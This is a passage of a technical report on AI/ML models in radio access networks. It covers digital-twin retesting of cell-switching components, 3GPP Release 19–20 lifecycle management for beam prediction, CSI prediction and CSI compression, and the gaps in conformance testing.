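Here $e_t$ is the latest measured traffic minus the corrected forecast, and the three constants set how strongly the correction responds to the latest error, the accumulated error and the change in error. If forecasts stay too low, the accumulated error grows until the correction removes the bias. On traffic data from Milan with artificial drift, the correction cut the average error by up to 30%.

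Correcting the model's forecast changes the component's decisions even though the model's parameters stay the same, so the earlier test results may no longer hold. A cap on the correction would help. With a cap of 10 percentage points of load, for example, engineers can run the digital twin tests with the forecast shifted by 10 points in each direction.

### AIDITA and updates prepared in a twin

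*An End-to-End Digital Twin Framework for Dynamic Traffic Analytics in O-RAN* (Navidan, Martín and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDITA, a system that moves learning out of the live controller. AIDITA keeps copies of the controller's traffic models in a digital twin and updates the copies in small steps, without full retraining. The updates use live KPMs and synthetic data from a generative model, which adds a wider range of network conditions.

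The team tested AIDITA on a real 5G testbed with two tasks, predicting traffic and detecting anomalies. The paper's abstract reports "significant improvements" over static models when traffic patterns shifted, but does not quantify them.

The design suits retesting well because an operator could freeze an updated copy and test it before it replaces the live model. For cell switching, however, AIDITA's models analyse traffic and do not control cells, so a twin that updates them may not predict how neighbouring cells respond to a switch-off. The synthetic data may also omit the effects of the new 5G routers if the generator learned from last year's traffic.

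*RANPilot* gives a better idea of how much time training a model before a planned network change can save. When Yu and colleagues updated their throughput predictor only after adding a cell, it took 29 minutes to get back to 95% of its best performance, including 25 minutes of data collection. Training a new model from scratch took 31 minutes. RANPilot instead applies the planned change in an emulator built from recent measurements and trains the model on the results in advance. After the real change, the predictor needed only 1.7 minutes to reach the same level, and the fault detector was 89% to 97.5% accurate from the start.

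The testbed recorded measurements every 40 milliseconds. A component that relies on 15-minute counters would have only one or two readings per cell after 25 minutes, so learning after the change could take days or weeks. Preparing in advance is therefore probably even more valuable for cell switching. Operators usually have time for this, since new carriers in the French network typically spent about five weeks in development and testing before they opened.

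This approach works for changes that the operator plans at sites with existing measurements. When the team emulated a site that no cell had served, the synthetic data matched the real network noticeably less well. An unplanned change leaves no time to prepare. The experiments covered at most four cells, about the size of one base station.

### When the twin and the model age together

A retest in the twin can also go wrong because the twin is out of date. Suppose engineers increase a coverage cell's bandwidth from 50 to 100 resource blocks and nobody updates the twin. A retrained model proposes a switch-off that would leave the coverage cell with 45 blocks in use. The real load would be 45%, but the twin calculates 90% and the operator rejects a good update. If the engineers had instead cut the bandwidth from 100 blocks to 50, the twin would calculate 45%, and the operator would approve an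 update that takes the real cell to 90% load.

The same change can also make the model outdated. After the bandwidth is halved, a model trained on the old network and a twin calibrated to that network may both wrongly treat the switch-off as safe. Their agreement is weak evidence, as it is when one twin supplies both the training data and the test. Only new measurements from the live network can reveal the error.

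It therefore makes sense to update the twin first and then test it with the version already in service. Engineers can replay a recent week in the twin and compare the loads, switch-offs and energy use with those in the live network that week. If the twin cannot reproduce the current version's results, it is not ready for testing the next version.

Some of this upkeep can be automated. *Towards a Robust Transport Network With Self-adaptive Network Digital Twin* (2025) uses a drift detector to check whether the traffic entering a twin still resembles earlier traffic. The paper's twin models a transport network, which links sites to each other, and a RAN twin could use a similar check. But a cell's bandwidth can change while its traffic stays the same, so the twin also needs every entry in the configuration log.

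In neighbourhood-sized areas of large French cities, new carriers may open weekly or more often. At one a week, a 100-day test campaign would span about 14 changes to the network. Engineers would have to run the digital twin much faster than real time, or run a short set of tests after each change and keep the full campaign for major updates.

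## Models inside the physical layer and user devices

An operator can retest, replace or withdraw a cell-switching component because it runs on the operator's own controllers. The operator has much less control over a model in a customer's phone, because the phone or chip maker trains the model, may update it without telling the operator, and usually keeps its design secret.

3GPP's radio groups have worked on four uses of models close to the radio signal:

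- **Beam prediction** measures a few antenna beams and estimates which of a larger set is strongest. The model can run in the phone or the base station.
- **Positioning** estimates a phone's location from radio signals. 3GPP distinguishes three cases, with the model in the phone (case 1), the base station (3a) or the network's location server (3b).
- **Channel-state prediction** runs only in the phone. Channel state information (CSI) describes how the radio path changes a signal on its way between the antennas. A report on a moving phone is slightly out of date when the base station uses it, so the model predicts the channel a little ahead.
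- **CSI compression** splits the model in two. As *Demonstrating Interoperable Channel State Feedback Compression with Machine Learning* (2025) describes, an encoder in the phone compresses the channel information and a compatible decoder in the base station reconstructs it.

Sim2Field's channel estimator was an easier case, because the whole model ran in the base station.

### Beam prediction, step by step

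3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0* allows a model to predict beams from current measurements of other beams or from past measurements. Take a phone that predicts the best of 32 beams from current measurements of eight:

1. The base station tells the phone which beams to measure and which to predict. It may add an associated ID, a number that stands for its beam arrangement.
2. The phone checks whether it has a suitable model and reports that beam prediction is applicable.
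3. The phone measures the strength of the eight beams. These eight values are the model's input.
4. The model outputs the number of the beam it expects to be strongest and, on some phones, the expected strength.
5. The phone reports this result, and the base station can transmit on that beam.

Suppose the model picks beam 19 and predicts a signal strength of −82 dBm. A sweep of all 32 beams then measures beam 19 at −83 dBm and beam 20 at −81 dBm. The prediction was off by only 1 dB, but using beam 19 instead of beam 20 loses 2 dB, or 37% of the available power.

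Measuring eight beams instead of 32 cuts the measurements by 75%, but the base station needs an occasional full sweep to check the model. With one full sweep in every 20 rounds, the average is $(19 \times 8 + 32)/20 = 9.2$ beams per round, a 71% reduction.

### The lifecycle that the radio groups studied

TR 38.843, 3GPP's *Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) for NR air interface* (2023), is the Release 18 study behind these features. It covers much the same lifecycle management as TS 28.105, but for models that affect the signals between a phone and a base station. According to *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G* (2026), Release 18 separated data collection, training, inference, monitoring and model transfer. Release 19 then added signalling for activating, switching and monitoring models and for falling back to conventional methods.

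**Data collection.** Even a model in the base station depends on phones for data, because only the phone can measure how strongly each beam arrives. Under 3GPP's procedure, phones log these measurements and stop when the memory set aside for them is full. 3GPP's September 2025 *Status Report to TSG* sets the minimum memory at 64 kilobytes. If each beam takes two bytes, that holds about 1,000 sweeps of 32 beams, or less than two minutes of data at ten sweeps a second. To train a model in the phone, the phone can ask the base station for suitable signals to measure, if the network allows this. 3GPP's radio groups left user consent for network-side collection to its security group.

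**Activation.** The phone decides whether its model suits the current conditions, partly using information that the network never receives. It has 16 milliseconds to respond to a new configuration. If the model has not loaded by then, the phone reports the function as inapplicable and sends an update later.

The base station starts model monitoring and makes the decisions, even when the model runs on the phone. 3GPP lets the phone send either measurements or performance figures that it has calculated itself. If the phone sends calculated figures, the operator relies on the phone's evaluation of its own model.

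If an AI function stops being applicable, the phone reports this but does not switch the function off itself. The base station should then deactivate it. *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G* found no time limits for switching or fallback in the work items it reviewed. If a phone reports a beam every 20 milliseconds, a two-second delay in deactivation allows 100 more beam choices after the phone has reported that the model is unsuitable.

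A model may also perform badly after the phone has reported it as applicable. The base station can then withdraw the function's configuration, but Release 19 gives it no way to correct how the phone determines when the model applies, so the phone may report the same model as applicable again.

### Management by functionality or by model identity

TR 38.843 describes two ways to manage a model in a phone. A phone might have separate beam-prediction models for city streets, suburbs and indoor use.

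| | By functionality | By model identity |
|---|---|---|
| What the phone reports | Beam prediction is applicable in this configuration | Which identified models it has |
| What the network can control | Beam prediction as a whole | Each identified model |
| What stays hidden | Which of the three models is running, and when the phone changes it | The model's design and parameters |

In Release 19, a phone's applicability reports cover functionalities rather than the individual models behind them. This protects the vendor's secrets and saves the network from tracking thousands of models. But if accuracy suddenly drops, the operator cannot tell whether the phone changed its model or the radio conditions changed.

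Model IDs give the network more control. Go, Park and Sung propose in *Model Adaptation for Lifecycle Management in AI-native 5G/6G Networks* that the network respond to poor performance by activating a more suitable model, using information from the phone. However, TR 38.843 allows the ID to be a logical label, so a vendor could replace the model and keep the same ID. The ID also may not match the entry in an operator's model register, since 3GPP's draft on aligning terms analyses model identifiers separately for five working groups.

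The associated ID lets a phone recognize the beam arrangement its model was trained on, without revealing the antenna design. The ID has 24 bits, enough for about 16.8 million values, and an operator can assign one value to a single cell or to several cells with similar beams. If engineers change the beams but keep the old ID, phones may keep using models trained for the old arrangement.

### Release 19, Release 20 and 6G

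| Use | Where the model runs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Beam prediction | Phone or base station | Specified in Release 19 |
| CSI prediction | Phone | Specified in Release 19 |
| Positioning | Phone, base station or location server | Specified in Release 19 |
| CSI compression | Split between phone and base station | Studied in Releases 18 and 19, passed to Release 20 for specification |

3GPP's signalling and network-architecture groups declared their Release 19 work complete in September 2025, but the performance requirements were still unfinished in February 2026. Compression took longer because, according to *Industrial Viewpoints on RAN Technologies for 6G* (2025), 3GPP wanted a better balance between performance and complexity. *A Tale of Two Mobile Generations* (2025) says Release 20 covers compression across antennas and frequencies but not over time. Sundberg's Ericsson presentation,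 *Will 6G be the first generation with an AI air interface* (2025), gives the end of December 2026 as the target for finishing and describes the split model as particularly hard to standardize.

3GPP (2026) reports that the 6G requirements study ended in March 2026 and that AI was one of its two most debated topics. According to a February 2026 3GPP summary, the 6G radio study includes lifecycle procedures and data collection, and the system must be able to operate without AI, which should preserve a conventional fallback. 3GPP's *Topic summary for [119][107-B] 6G AI (part II)* (2026) covers another candidate, predicting the smoothed signal measurements that networks use for handovers. 3GPP is still studying whether this prediction is feasible.

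### What the conformance tests measure

RAN4, the 3GPP group responsible for radio performance, writes requirements that a laboratory can check by connecting a phone to equipment that imitates a base station. This suits a market with many vendors, because the laboratory doesn't need to inspect the model on the phone.

For CSI prediction, the main measure is a throughput ratio:

$$\gamma = \frac{\text{throughput with the phone's predictions}}{\text{throughput with random antenna settings}}$$

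The laboratory sets the signal level so that the phone's predictions give 90% of the maximum throughput. 3GPP's *WF on requirements for AI/ML air interface normative work* (2026), a record of RAN4's agreements from February, sets $\gamma$, the minimum ratio of this throughput to the throughput with random settings, at 2.2. Random settings may therefore reach at most $90\%/2.2 \approx 41\%$ of the maximum.

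According to 3GPP's *Topic summary for [116][131] NR_AIML_air_part1* (2026), Huawei and OPPO had proposed 1.8, the existing requirement for conventional prediction. MediaTek's simulations gave ratios between 2.3 and 3.4. The pass mark is stricter than the existing requirement but just below MediaTek's weakest result. RAN4 had agreed in November 2025 to base it on the worst simulated model that at least matched reusing the last measurement. A pass rules out a poor model under the test conditions but gives little information about how good the model is.

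A generalization test checks whether an AI model also works outside the conditions it handles best. 3GPP's *WF on [116bis][112] R19 AI for air interface* (2025) lists different data rates, different channel models or both as options, and leaves open how to quantify the result. RAN4 later chose to add a second channel model, in which echoes typically spread over 300 nanoseconds instead of the first model's 30. This could catch an AI model that works only when the spread is short.

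Both channels have a Doppler frequency of 20 Hz, a measure of how fast the channel changes as the phone moves. It is given by $f_D = v f_c/c$, where $v$ is the phone's speed, $f_c$ the carrier frequency and $c$ the speed of light. At 3.5 GHz, 20 Hz corresponds to about 6 km/h, while a car at 50 km/h produces about 160 Hz. MediaTek notes that the benefit of prediction depends strongly on Doppler, so passing a test at walking pace is weak evidence that a model will work in a car.

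Apple objected that changing the channel model or data rate does not meaningfully test generalization. The objection is reasonable because the test channels are public and a vendor can train on both. The tests would still catch a vendor that had not trained on both.

The beam test is harder to build. The planned chamber has four probes in one plane, and the laboratory turns the phone between runs. To reproduce a street there, RAN4 considered cutting a standard channel from 24 groups of reflections to six. Xiaomi warned that the best beam in the reduced channel is nearly always one of the same few, so a model could score well without generalizing.

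The proposed pass rule in 3GPP's *WF on [117][112] R19 AI for air interface* (2025) requires the chosen beam to be within $X$ dB of the best one in $Y$% of cases, with both numbers still to be set. In the earlier example, beam 19 was 2 dB below the best, so it would pass with $X = 3$ and fail with $X = 1$. ZTE warned that a large margin would let any phone pass.

For positioning models that run on the phone, RAN4 agreed to test only the reporting delay, so a phone could pass by promptly reporting a position that is 200 metres off.

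### Nobody checks the phone's own grades

The network may rely on the phone's performance figures to decide on fallback, so their accuracy matters. For CSI prediction, the phone calculates a similarity score:

$$\text{SGCS} = \frac{|v^{H}\hat{v}|^2}{\|v\|^2\,\|\hat{v}\|^2}$$

Here $v$ describes the actual channel across the antennas, $v^H$ is its conjugate transpose and $\hat{v}$ is the estimate. A score of 1 means a perfect match in direction, and 0 means no match. The phone calculates one score for its prediction and another for the last measured channel, and comparing them shows whether prediction helped.

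Companies disagreed on how to test these scores. Samsung proposed checking the ratio of the two, but Qualcomm pointed out that the ratio can look good when both scores are poor. For example, scores of 0.90 and 0.60 give the same ratio as 0.15 and 0.10. Nokia proposed checking that the scores stay stable while the channel doesn't change, although a phone that always reported 0.95 would pass. Apple wanted no accuracy requirement, because the true channel is known only inside the phone. RAN4 decided in February 2026 not to specify an accuracy metric for monitoring in Release 19.

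3GPP decided against Release 19 requirements for model updates and activation, so a test result applies only to the model version tested in the laboratory. If the vendor later replaces that version, the operator may first learn of a problem from its own throughput counters.

### Two halves from two companies

With CSI compression, a good encoder can still fail when paired with a good decoder. If ten phone models and five base-station products each have three versions in use, there are $30 \times 15 = 450$ possible encoder-decoder pairs.

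RAN4's solution is to specify a test decoder for the laboratory and a reference encoder that gives companies a common basis for training. Rohde & Schwarz's *ML-based CSI-RS feedback enhancements* describes an early demonstration of a similar idea. The company's decoder worked with an encoder that Qualcomm had trained by a different method, because both had started from agreed reference models.

3GPP's *Ad-hoc minutes for [119][214] NR_AIML_air_Ph2* (2026) records the design work in May. The aim is to keep the encoder within 500,000 parameters and 8 million operations per run. Apple reported that a larger decoder raised the similarity score by 1.8%, while the test-equipment maker Rohde & Schwarz wanted a decoder that existing equipment can run. The companies also planned a shared dataset, to which each would contribute about 1.3 million simulated channel samples, based on the dimensions in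 the minutes.

Using a test decoder means running one test per encoder instead of testing hundreds of encoder-decoder pairs. But an encoder that works with the test decoder may do worse with a commercial decoder of a different design. The models are meant to handle up to four parallel data streams, but the performance requirements cover only two, so a fault in the third or fourth could go unnoticed.

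Updates also create a risk that the phone will switch to a new encoder before the base station switches decoders. The base station may then reconstruct the wrong channel and aim its signal badly. *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G* notes that Release 20 adds model pairing but not the rules for keeping a pair consistent or recovering from a mismatch.

### How well the models carry over to new sites

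Most of the figures in RAN4's discussions compare simulated channels. In MediaTek's simulations, the gain from CSI prediction fell from 4.2 dB with short echoes to 3.3–3.5 dB with long ones in one set-up, and from 1.6 dB to 1.2–1.3 dB in another. Qualcomm found that a model trained on a mix of three Doppler frequencies did almost as well as models trained for each one. These results are encouraging, but they don't involve a real site.

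There is less evidence from over-the-air tests. Samsung Research's *Large Scale AI CSI Compression for 6G FR3* describes a compression model trained only on synthetic data and tested over the air without further tuning. Sim2Field's gain from training on the test room suggests that general-purpose models lose some performance at each site. Neither study tested the same model across many sites, and an operator would need those results before relying on it nationwide.

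### What a digital twin can contribute

A twin can supply the site-specific channels that the standard tests lack. For each spot around a base station, ray tracing can calculate the strength of all 32 beams. Engineers can use these values to train a beam model in the base station, or to find pairs of spots that give the same eight measurements but have different best beams. No model can choose the best beam at both spots from those measurements alone, so the operator could measure other beams there.

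A twin can also test monitoring and fallback, because engineers can put a deliberately bad model in a simulated phone. Suppose a healthy model picks a poor beam in 5% of checks and a faulty one in 30%, and the base station falls back after four or more poor choices in 20 checks. If the checks are independent, this rule catches 89% of faulty models but also triggers fallback for 1.6% of healthy ones. Engineers can use the twin to measure how much worse the rule performs when a phone lies on a table and all 20 checks are nearly identical, and how long users have poor service before the fallback takes effect.

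The twin cannot predict how a phone's AI model will behave if engineers have no access to that model. They can substitute their own, but the vendor's model may fail where theirs does not. A better test is to connect a real phone to a channel emulator that reproduces the twin's channels, much as Sim2Field did with standard channels. This tests the vendor's actual model without requiring the vendor to disclose it, but it covers only the version on that phone.

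After that, the operator depends on live monitoring and can group results by phone type and software version, which the network can read from the phone's equipment identity. If one group's results get worse overnight while others in the same cells don't, a model update is a likely cause, and the base stations can turn the function off for those phones.
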